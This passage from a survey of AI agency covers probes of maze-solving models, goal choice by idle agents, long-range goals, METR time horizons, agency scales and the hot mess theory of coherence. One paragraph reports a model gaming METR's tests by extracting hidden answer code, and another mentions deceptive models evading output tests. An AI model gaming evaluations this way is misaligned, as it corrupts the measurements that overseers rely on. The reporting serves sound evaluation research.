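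On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the blurred map that the probe reconstructed, so the model may have been heading for the target with a faulty idea of where things were. Overall, though, the model's moves fit the real maze slightly better than the reconstructed map, with about 87% optimal in the real maze and 82.5% on the map.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves together. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% by guessing. Before the reasoning, it got all of the next five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% by guessing. For sequences of five moves or more, it was more accurate before the reasoning than after. Writing out the reasoning apparently made the model's longer plan harder to predict, even though it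 made the next move easier to predict.

A probe can read information that the model may not use. When the researchers replaced activations with those from a maze where the target or the model's own position had moved, the model's choices changed only if the replacement covered every layer at once. The probe results are evidence that the model represents a target and part of the route to it. But the probes used mazes with a single goal and no keys, so they do not show that the model represents a key as a means of opening a door.

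### Steps that the situation suggests

An agent can carry out a sensible-looking series of steps without checking them against its goal. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced language-model agents' task descriptions with "xxxx" partway through simulated household, science and shopping tasks. The agents could ask what the task was, but GPT-5.6-Sol took another action anyway in 81.3% of responses in the household tasks, 36.7% in the science tasks and 94.6% in the shopping tasks. In the household tasks, it acted 99.7% of the time when the situation suggested a particular next step, such as putting down a book when it was beside a shelf and holding one, and 28.9% of the time when it still had to make a choice.

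This does not prove that the agent was acting from habit, because its earlier actions were still visible and it could have guessed its task from them. A clearer test is to give the agent a new task for which the suggested step is wrong. Liu and colleagues did this with smaller models while training them on recorded examples of successful work. In most settings, the models became more likely to take the old step despite the new task as training went on. One correctly restated that it had to put two phones in a safe, and then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. By the definition above, this was not a subgoal of the new task, although it would have looked like one under the old task.

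### From given steps to chosen ends

Systems differ in how much of a plan they decide themselves. A washing machine follows steps that its makers set. A language-model agent that has to buy a cinema ticket chooses subgoals, such as reading reviews. A person can also decide whether going to the cinema is worth doing.

Definitions of an AI agent differ on how much control a system must have over its own goals. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser's 1997 definition requires a system to act "in pursuit of its own agenda", while Michael Wooldridge's 1999 definition requires only that it act autonomously to meet its design objectives.

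*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) rates systems from level 0 to level 5. At level 4 a system starts activities from its own internal state and sets subgoals, and at level 5 it sets and revises its own goals. To reach level 4 while idle, a system must pass the Idle-Gap Test, which requires it to keep doing something that derives from its internal state after all prompts, schedules and outside events have stopped. For forming goals, Presgraves rates the coding agent Claude Code at level 3 while it works and level 0 while it is idle. Of the six systems he rates, only Airi, an AI companion, passes the test. But he built Airi and did all the rating himself, and he rated the other systems mainly from their documentation.

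The Idle-Gap Test also doesn't measure where goals come from. A night watchman makes his rounds without anyone prompting him, but the goal is still his employer's. A system also doesn't have to climb the ladder in order. Long before a newborn baby can choose a subgoal, it has final goals that it didn't choose, such as being fed and held, which it apparently wants for their own sake.

### Whether people choose their final goals

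Adults may not choose their final goals either. Suppose a student devotes her life to medicine in order to relieve suffering. Medicine is then a means, and relieving suffering is her final goal unless she wants that for some further reason. Eventually she reaches something she wants for no further reason, and it is hard to see how she could have chosen that for a reason.

The argument shows that nobody chooses all of their ends from nothing, but more limited choice is still possible. Many ends are vague, so people have to decide what they consist of. If someone who wants to live well decides that living well includes music, then music is part of the end rather than a means to it. People can also take up an activity for one reason and come to value it for itself. For example, someone might choose to join a choir to make friends, then come to love the singing without having chosen to. People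 also sometimes want to have different desires, and work to acquire them.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared how five language models and 175 people chose their own goals in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions and tried to guess its recipe of two or four ingredients. A surprise test on all the recipes followed. People tried a range of potions and gradually learned them. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B chose easy potions more often than people did and tended to repeat the same one. They brewed more successfully than people during the game but did worse on the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro made choices much more like people's and got nearly perfect scores on the recipes it had practised.

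The players got no extra pay or credit for learning recipes, so curiosity probably explains much of the human effort. But making a potion was at most a subgoal of satisfying that curiosity, and the experimenters had supplied the list. The study is evidence about how people and models select among goals, not about where final goals come from.

### Language-model agents with no task

Many agents do very little when nobody gives them a task. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models simulated records from public services, such as hospital staffing plans, with prompts like "Do what you want." The agents read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced something or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. In 32.4% of runs, they said they needed an instruction. When the prompt asked for a summary, they produced something in 86.0% of runs. Most of the models were small or old,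 and none could ask a user questions, so some may have been inactive because they were waiting for instructions.

Agents were busier in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025), which covers 18 runs of six models. GPT-5 and o3 started projects in all six of their runs, including a new algorithm inspired by ants. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote philosophy about its own nature in all three of its runs. No agent asked for more capabilities. However, the prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, so it already had a goal of sorts.

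The goals an agent chooses often depend on which model it runs on. In *AI Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, changkun found that in repeated trials on a clean computer, Claude always built Conway's Game of Life, a simulation of cells on a grid, and Codex always built a to-do app. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) told an agent based on a small model to invent its own tasks, and it wrote calculators, password generators and prime-number checkers. They note that such tasks are common in training data. People's ambitions also depend a lot on what they have seen others do, but people seem to vary far more than repeated runs of one model.

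More capable models can sustain more varied projects. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with no task. The agents drew patterns with blocks, invented sports and tested the island's physics. One tried to reach the highest point and failed. It then discovered that it could put down a rock to stand on, so it carried the rock uphill, stacked blocks on top and jumped across from there. Moving the rock was a subgoal in the full sense, and the agent had also set the final goal of reaching the highest point. Another agent claimed a record of 50 juggling catches, but checked its log and found that the blocks had never really left its hands. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

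These goals may still not have been final. The agents' instructions described them as curious and easily bored, and a program prompted them to continue whenever they stopped. If an agent climbs a hill because its instructions describe it as curious, climbing is a subgoal of following those instructions. One could test this by telling the agent, halfway up, that exploration no longer matters and that it has other work to do. If it drops the climb at once, climbing was a subgoal. If it neglects the new work to keep returning to the hill, and finds new routes when the old one is closed, reaching the top has probably become a final goal.

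## What counts as pursuing a goal over the long range

The agents that Cloos and colleagues left on a simulated island were active for 30 hours, but that alone does not make their pursuits long-range, since an agent can fill 30 hours with ten-minute projects. "Long-range" has at least five meanings, and a system can be long-range in one sense but not the others.

Reach is how far in the future an outcome can be and still affect what a system does now. A thirty-year-old who pays into a pension has a reach of several decades.

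A system can pursue a goal that lies much further ahead than the steps it plans. AlphaZero's search usually stops well before the end of a chess game, but its learned evaluation estimates the final result, and that estimate affects its choice of opening moves.

Persistence is how long a system keeps working towards the same goal. A man who spends all day looking for his keys is persistent, although he may be only a minute away from finding them.

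Task length is how long a task would take a human. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers by hand takes several hours because it requires 10,000 single-digit multiplications. A computer does it almost instantly, without planning ahead.

Scale is the size of the outcome a system cares about. Ngo lists it among the abilities that make up agency, meaning that a system's choices are sensitive to effects over large distances or long periods. The biologist Michael Levin uses the term "cognitive light cone" for the largest region of space and time that a system's goals can cover. A bacterium's goals concern the sugar around it now, whereas a person can work for a result on another continent after her own death. Both ideas combine time with other kinds of size, but a goal's time span can vary separately from its size in other respects. A large goal can be short-term, such as ending a famine this month,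 and a person can spend fifty years on something as small as training a bonsai tree.

### How distant rewards lose weight

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, designers can set the reach they want with a number between 0 and 1 called the discount factor, γ. The program learns to maximise a weighted sum of its rewards, in which each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ:

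V = r₀ + γ × r₁ + γ² × r₂ + … = Σ γ^t × r_t

If the discount factor γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight (0.99^100). A reward 1,000 steps away keeps only about 0.004%, so it would have to be about 23,000 times as large as an immediate reward to count as much.

The weights of all future steps add up to 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This sum is called the effective horizon. For γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, because a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth as much as 100 undiscounted rewards of 1.

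| γ | Effective horizon | Weight after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 35% | 0.003% | Practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Steps beyond the effective horizon still carry weight. With γ = 0.99, more than a third of the total weight lies beyond step 100. The horizon is measured in steps, so converting it to clock time requires knowing how long a step lasts. A hundred steps is ten seconds for a program that acts ten times a second, and more than eight years for a company that revises its plans once a month.

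Suppose a program can choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after 100 steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the later reward is worth 2 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.73, so the program should take the 1. With γ = 0.999, the later reward is worth about 1.81, so it should wait. An observer who doesn't know γ could estimate it by raising the later reward until the program starts to wait. If this happens at about 2.7, γ is about 0.99.

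The discount factor is part of the objective that designers choose for training, and the trained program may not weigh outcomes in the same way. Some programs need no discount. AlphaZero's training counts a win on move 100 as much as a win on move 20, so it rewards winning at any point in the game but gives no extra reward for winning quickly.

### Four hard cases

| Case | Reach | Look-ahead depth | Persistence | Task length | Scale |
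|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat that runs for thirty years | The present reading | None | Thirty years | Seconds per switch | One house |
| Squirrel that stores nuts purely by instinct | The present nut | None | Weeks each autumn | No human timing | Food for one animal |
| AlphaZero in a 100-move game | The end of the game | Part of the game | Hours | Hours | One game |
| Agent that solves 1,000 separate one-hour problems | The end of each problem | Part of each problem | Until the batch is done | One hour | One answer at a time |

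Persistence is not enough to count as pursuing a long-range goal. A thermostat may control a house's heating for thirty years, but it would still switch the heating on today if the owners planned to demolish the house tomorrow. Its work over those years consists of many short responses, and the last does not depend on any plan made at the start.

The squirrel is a harder case because winter does help explain its behaviour. Squirrels that stored food survived more winters and left more young, so natural selection spread the instinct. The design objective therefore spans months, but a squirrel that stores nuts by pure instinct need not represent winter or anticipate hunger. Experiments on food-storing are needed to tell whether any animal does more than this.

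The batch of 1,000 problems may be part of a long-range project even if the agent has no long-range goal. The person who chose the problems may be pursuing a result years away while the agent considers only the current problem, just as a bricklayer can lay today's bricks the same way whether the architect has planned a church or a garage.

### Changing the distant outcome

These cases suggest that a pursuit is long-range to the extent that present choices would change if the distant outcome, or the route to it, changed. An observer can test this by changing something some distance ahead, letting the system find out, and keeping everything nearer the same. If a student stops revising today because the university has cancelled an exam in June, her revision was directed at least as far ahead as June. The same is true if she keeps revising but switches subjects because the exam now covers different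 material.

The system has to be able to learn of the change, because it can respond to the future only through information about it. A traveller who buys a ticket for a train that will break down has still planned the trip if she had no way of knowing about the breakdown.

The criterion classifies the thermostat, the instinctive squirrel and the batch of problems correctly. In the batch, telling the agent that problem 900 is cancelled makes no difference to how it solves problem 1. But if the answers all had to fit into one final report, a change to the report could affect its work on problem 1, and the same 1,000 hours would include the pursuit of a long-range goal.

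The answer is less clear for chess programs. A human who learns before a game that a draw will be enough to win the tournament would probably choose a safer opening. Shannon's program would open as before, because its search does not reach the end of the game and its evaluation counts pieces. AlphaZero would also play much as before, because its network learned to estimate results with a draw worth less than a win. It would adapt fully only after new training. But it can respond immediately to changes that its search covers, such as an extra pawn that would prevent a capture several moves later.

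Whether a system counts as pursuing a long-range goal depends on how much time we allow it to respond to a change. A person can revise a plan in an afternoon, AlphaZero needs retraining, and a population of squirrels might lose its instinct to store food after many generations without winter. Given enough time, natural selection responds to winter, but this is a fact about the population, not about an individual squirrel burying a nut.

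The criterion can also miss a long-range pursuit. Someone saving to buy a house in ten years may save just as much if she decides to spend the money on her children's education instead, because money is useful for both goals. An observer could still detect the pursuit by testing more drastic changes, such as telling her that the savings will be worthless in ten years, or by watching a series of choices instead of one. Someone who refuses to reconsider a twenty-year plan whatever happens is harder to classify. The criterion gives him little reach, although he may have thought carefully about the distant outcome when he made the plan.

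The criterion can also wrongly count a system as pursuing a long-range goal. A program that prices bonds changes today's price if a payment due in thirty years changes. At 3% interest, a payment of 100 in thirty years is worth about 41 now, and the program calculates this without trying to bring anything about. The criterion therefore works only for a system that we already have some reason to think is pursuing a goal. It measures how far ahead the pursuit extends, but not how the system chooses its actions or whether the goal is its own.

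### How METR measures task length

Task length has become the best-known measure of progress in AI agents, largely because of METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced its time horizon. The calculation has four steps:

1. Assemble a suite of tasks that a program can score automatically. The original suite had 170, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One very short task asked which of four files was a shell script, which took people three seconds. One of the hardest was to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster, which took eight hours.
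2. Time skilled people on the tasks. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts that lasted 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.
3. Let an AI agent try the tasks, and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success p from the human time t:

   ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

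The number α reflects how capable the agent is, and β how steeply its chances of success fall each time the task length doubles. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The left side of the formula is 0 there, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

Suppose an agent has a time horizon of one hour and β is 0.6. The curve then predicts:

| Time the task takes a human | Agent's chance of success |
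|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |

The agent's 80% time horizon is 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% time horizon. Kwa and colleagues found roughly the same ratio in real models.

A model with a 50% success rate at a given task length may succeed every time on some tasks of that length and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

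### From fifty minutes to a working week

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at around 50 minutes, and found that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress then seemed to speed up. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

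The suite soon became too easy. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The current figures come from METR's November 2026 update. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities that matter for AI research, using a suite with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. The rise from 50 minutes to about 40 hours in twenty months fits that rate, since it amounts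 to between five and six doublings.

The results were weaker where success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal says that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it. There are too few judgment tasks to predict how fast this progress will continue.

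One likely reason for the difference is that developers can train models by trial and error on tasks that a program can check. This is harder when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. Many long-range goals are like this, so strong results on checkable tasks may overstate how well a model would pursue them.

### How precise the numbers are

A time horizon depends on who provided the human timings. In one of Kwa and colleagues' experiments, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems in METR's own software than its maintainers did. METR therefore compares AI with a capable newcomer to a project. Of the 31 tasks in its January 2026 suite that take eight hours or more, METR had human timings for only five and used estimates for the rest. Human times in the November suite are also mostly estimates.

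*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to account for this uncertainty. METR leaves out failed human attempts, and including them raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every time horizon by the same amount leaves the growth rate unchanged. An error that affects long tasks more than short ones would change the growth rate, and the missing human timings are mostly for long tasks.

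Another criticism concerns the shape of the curve. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced log₂ t with a flexible function f that the data could bend:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Nguyen and Fithian found that f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes three. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Their curves predicted results on tasks held back from the fitting better than the straight-line version did on all twelve of their measures.

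They do not dispute the exponential growth. When they calculated each system's ability without converting it into human time, the rescaled scores almost matched METR's original chart, so the chart may track ability quite well even where its minutes are misleading. But they warn that f could be flat or steep again for tasks longer than those in their data, so a working week may not be five times as hard for AI as a working day.

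Cheating makes measurements of time horizons more uncertain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. For example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts.

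### Long tasks and long reach

METR's time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI can do, based on how long the task takes a person. METR warns that it is not the length of time an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, partly because they often write a whole program in one go, while a person would write and test it bit by bit. An agent with a time horizon of eight hours could therefore never work for more than two hours.

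METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because several people could easily solve them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like repairing a complex program, where each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. But such a task mainly requires memory. An agent could do it well by always dealing with the latest fault, without considering the state of the program a week later.

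A time horizon can also grow without any increase in reach or look-ahead depth. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long the task takes a human. It will finish a 69-minute task about half the time, because 0.99^69 ≈ 0.5. If its developers reduce the chance to 0.5%, its time horizon doubles to about 138 minutes, although it plans exactly as before. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth they observed mainly to greater reliability and adaptability to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use.

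Success rates alone do not show which of these improved. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of AI on mathematical programming problems, fitted a curve in which the chance of success falls exponentially with the time humans take, as it does for the agent with the constant risk of a mistake. The study ranked the models in nearly the same order as METR's method. It treats METR's time horizons as useful summaries of results on one set of problems, not as measures of how a model solves them.

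To measure an agent's reach, researchers would have to vary a distant outcome and see whether the agent's present choices change. They could ask two copies of an agent to build the same small program, but tell only one that the program will have to serve a million users next year. If that copy chose a different design at the start, the expectation of those users would have affected its choice. Two agents with the same time horizon could give different results on this test.

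Models may manage much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies to estimate that their models could manage tasks of 16 and 9 minutes at a success rate of 80%. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, but they came from an index of other benchmarks, not from direct measurements by METR. Impossible tasks could also affect the comparison, because if they make up more than a fifth of what employees assign, no model can reach 80% at any length. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, provides separate evidence of a gap. Hong tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

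Time horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. A researcher who helped write the 2025 paper noted in a piece for METR that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involved using a computer by sight, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. He estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

He also doubted that anyone could say what a time horizon of several years would mean. Most human projects of that length involve other people, who give instructions, check results and change their minds. An AI with a three-year time horizon might be able to do the whole job alone, or only with as much guidance from a manager as a human employee gets. METR's suite contained no tasks in which the agent worked with a person over several exchanges, so its results could not distinguish between these two possibilities.

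## Agency as several dimensions, and whether they form one scale

A time horizon gives each AI agent a single number, but researchers who want to describe agency as a whole usually rate a system on several dimensions.

Ngo lists six abilities, each of which comes in degrees. He wanted to know which systems might seek power as a means to other ends, so his list concerns how a system thinks.

| Ability | What it involves | What a lack of it can look like |
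|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understanding that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | A detailed model of physics that leaves out the computer it runs on |
| Planning | Considering many possible courses of action, including long ones | A question-answering system that can only split a question into parts |
| Consequentialism | Choosing between plans by the value of their outcomes | A person who keeps a promise whatever the result |
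| Scale | Taking account of effects that are far away or far in the future | An agent that cares only about small, local events |
| Coherence | Being united behind the plan it judges best | A person torn between two goals |
| Flexibility | Adapting its plans as circumstances change | An agent that repeats a routine that no longer works |

Ngo thinks a calculator probably has none of these abilities. A GPS navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it reroutes drivers according to traffic, and it may have traces of the others. Most animals are self-aware, consequentialist and coherent to various degrees. He calls the list a starting point.

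### Lists made for other purposes

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, wanted to anticipate the harm that new systems might do. They name four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it.
- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world without a human in between.
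- Goal-directedness: how far it acts as if its makers had built it to achieve a measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach into the future.

Their example is a literature review. Someone with a search engine has to type queries, choose papers, read them and write the review. A more agentic system can produce the review when given only the subject. WebGPT, an early language model that could browse the web, did this to some extent. The user saves work but no longer decides which papers are relevant.

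Kasirzadeh and Gabriel divide agency into four dimensions for people who write rules for AI: autonomy (acting without outside direction), efficacy (having an effect on the environment), goal complexity and generality. Each dimension has levels from 0 to 5. Efficacy depends on both how much a system controls and the kind of environment it acts in. Limited control gets a 1 in a simulation but a 3 in the physical world, where mistakes may be irreversible. The dimensions also call for different rules. For example, a highly autonomous system may need constant monitoring, while a very general one may need rules that cover more than one industry.

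Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not require a system to have human-like mental states to count as an agent. They depart from the philosophical view that agency requires intentional action, for which they cite Dung (2024) among others.

Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, adds a test that a system must pass to count as an agent. The system must have a lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through several steps, and keep track of the state of its environment between interactions. A basic chatbot fails this test. Bent then rates the systems that pass it on five dimensions.

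| | Ngo | Chan and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Bent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuing goals | Consequentialism | Goal-directedness | Goal complexity | Goal complexity |
| Planning ahead | Planning, scale | Long-term planning | Part of goal complexity | Part of the entry test |
| Working without direction | – | Underspecification | Autonomy | Autonomy |
| Affecting the world | – | Directness of impact | Efficacy | Environmental interaction |
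| Adapting | Flexibility | – | Part of goal complexity | Learning and adaptation |
| Consistency | Coherence | – | – | Temporal coherence |
| Range of tasks | – | – | Generality | – |
| Understanding its own place in the world | Self-awareness | – | – | – |

All four lists include goals and planning, and they differ mostly because they serve different purposes. A prisoner in solitary confinement keeps all the abilities on Ngo's list, but would get low ratings for autonomy and efficacy on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's. Those ratings are reasonable for judging how much harm he can do today, but not for predicting what he would do after his release.

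### Why changing the weights can reverse the order

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated several systems, including AlphaGo, a Waymo self-driving car, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a 2024 language model) with access to tools. They did not add up the ratings. The table adds up the ratings for three of their dimensions, first with equal weights and then with generality counted three times.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Generality | Equal weights | Generality × 3 |
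|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |

With equal weights the car has more agency than the language model, and with the other weights it has less. In general, if the weights are w_A, w_E and w_G, the car's lead is:

w_A + w_E − w_G

The car is ahead whenever autonomy and efficacy together count for more than generality. Nothing in the ratings determines whether they should.

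AlphaGo doesn't score higher than either of the other systems on any dimension, so it comes last as long as no weight is negative and efficacy or generality has a positive weight.

Mathematicians call this kind of order a partial order. One system ranks above another if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If each system is higher on some dimension, neither ranks above the other, and they are called incomparable. This differs from a tie, where a small improvement to either system would put it ahead. If Waymo's autonomy rose from 4 to 5, the car would still be less general than Claude, so the two would still be incomparable.

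Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also rated ChatGPT-3.5, and they rated all four systems for goal complexity. On the full ratings, three of the six pairs have a definite order: AlphaGo ranks below both Claude and the car, and ChatGPT-3.5 ranks below Claude. The other three pairs are incomparable.

More dimensions make a definite order between two systems less likely. If their ratings were unrelated across dimensions and never equal, the chance that one system was ahead on all k dimensions would be 2 × (½)^k. That is one in eight for four dimensions and one in 64 for seven. Real abilities may rise and fall together, and a single scale would then lose little information, but showing this requires measuring many systems.

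Equal weights do not avoid the problem, because the levels are only ranked. Nobody has shown that moving from level 2 to level 3 is as large a change in generality as it is in autonomy. If level 3 in generality were worth 5 points, Claude would lead the car 11 to 10 with equal weights.

A single dimension can include several others. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, collected ways of measuring Bent's five dimensions. Under environmental interaction alone, they list navigation, tool use, spatial reasoning, consistency and robustness, among others. A common navigation score multiplies success by the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, so an agent that reaches its goal by a route twice as long as the shortest one scores ½. One measure of tool use gives +1 for the best use of a tool, −1 for misuse and −½ for ignoring a better tool. Combining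 these two scores into one rating for environmental interaction again requires weights.

### The case for a single score

A single number is still useful for charting progress and setting legal limits. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, argue that regulators should measure and limit agency directly, separately from intelligence. They propose compulsory tests before release, limits for particular industries, insurance premiums that depend on agency, and a ceiling for all developers.

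Boddy and Joseph propose measuring three dimensions of agency: how rigidly a system keeps its preferences across tasks, how far it proceeds without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. Probes would estimate each one from the model's internal activity, and "agency sliders" would change that activity to turn each dimension up or down. They expect this to be harder for a deceptive model to evade than a test of its outputs. They have not yet shown that such probes work, and acknowledge that the approach needs testing on different kinds of agent.

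Their examples suggest that a single overall limit on agency would be too crude. They think an agent that runs critical infrastructure could have low rigidity and low independence but high persistence, to make it reliable. A research assistant might need more independence. A regulator could allow for these differences by setting a separate limit on each dimension, without having to decide which agent has more agency overall.

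An insurer needs a single number because a customer pays a single premium. That number is an estimate of expected losses, so the insurer could use accident records to estimate how much each dimension of agency contributes to losses and weight it accordingly. Those weights would be justified only for predicting losses. A company that wants to know which agent can take over most of an employee's work might need different ones.

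Presgraves's Autonomous Agency Scale comes close to a single score. It averages ratings on seven dimensions into one score for when a system is working and another for when it is idle, and Presgraves deliberately keeps the two separate.

| System | Average while working | Average while idle |
|---|---|---|
| Airi | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Hermes Agent | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code | 2.29 | 0.57 |
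| Siri | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT | 1.57 | 0.86 |

Siri's average rating is higher than ChatGPT's when the systems are working but lower when they are idle, so the same scale gives two different orders. Presgraves says that averaging assumes equal steps on the scale and equal weights for the dimensions, that no one has established either, and that the separate ratings are more informative.

Airi, the AI companion that Presgraves built, scores at least as high as Claude Code on all seven dimensions, so changing the weights could not reverse their order, though changing the dimensions could. The current dimensions include social agency, creative agency and keeping an identity over time, which suit a companion better than a coding tool. Presgraves acknowledges that he developed the scale alongside the systems he first meant to rate, and that high scores may partly reflect this. Airi's idle score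 also depends on a disputed distinction between what wakes the program, which is a timer, and what it then does, which Presgraves counts as self-directed because the content comes from its internal state. He says a rater who rejected this reasoning would give the affected dimensions at most a 2 instead of a 4.

### Whether more intelligent systems are more coherent

Coherence is one of the hardest dimensions to measure. An important argument about AI risk holds that a very capable AI could do enormous harm by pursuing a slightly wrong goal, which assumes that the AI would be coherent enough to pursue it consistently. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubted this assumption because humans, apparently the most intelligent animals, are often inconsistent and self-defeating. He proposed the "hot mess theory", that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

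He tested the theory by surveying 14 scientists he knew. Four of them listed 60 entities: AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and organisations. One group then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence. He did not tell them his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, those ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. AI models also ranked as far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

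The survey is weak evidence about coherence itself, as Sohl-Dickstein partly acknowledges. The scientists largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may have each understood the question about coherence differently. He also suggests that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones and seem less so only because people understand fewer of their actions.

The question put to the scientists had three parts: how well a single fixed utility function explains the behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far it avoids undermining itself. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, an online essay about a later study, pointed out that behaviour can do well on one part and badly on another. A person with many complicated goals is hard to describe with one simple function but may pursue them all effectively, while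 someone who keeps making and abandoning the same resolution undermines herself even if the goal is simple.

A system can become less coherent and still have more effect on the world. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that a system's effectiveness is roughly its capability multiplied by the share of that capability it applies coherently. If capability rises from 10 to 100 while the coherently applied share falls from a half to a fifth, effectiveness rises from 5 to 20. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a reply to the survey, proposes asking how much a system influences its environment instead of how coherent it is.

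### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with a measurement. They gave language models the same task at least 30 times and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of 0.

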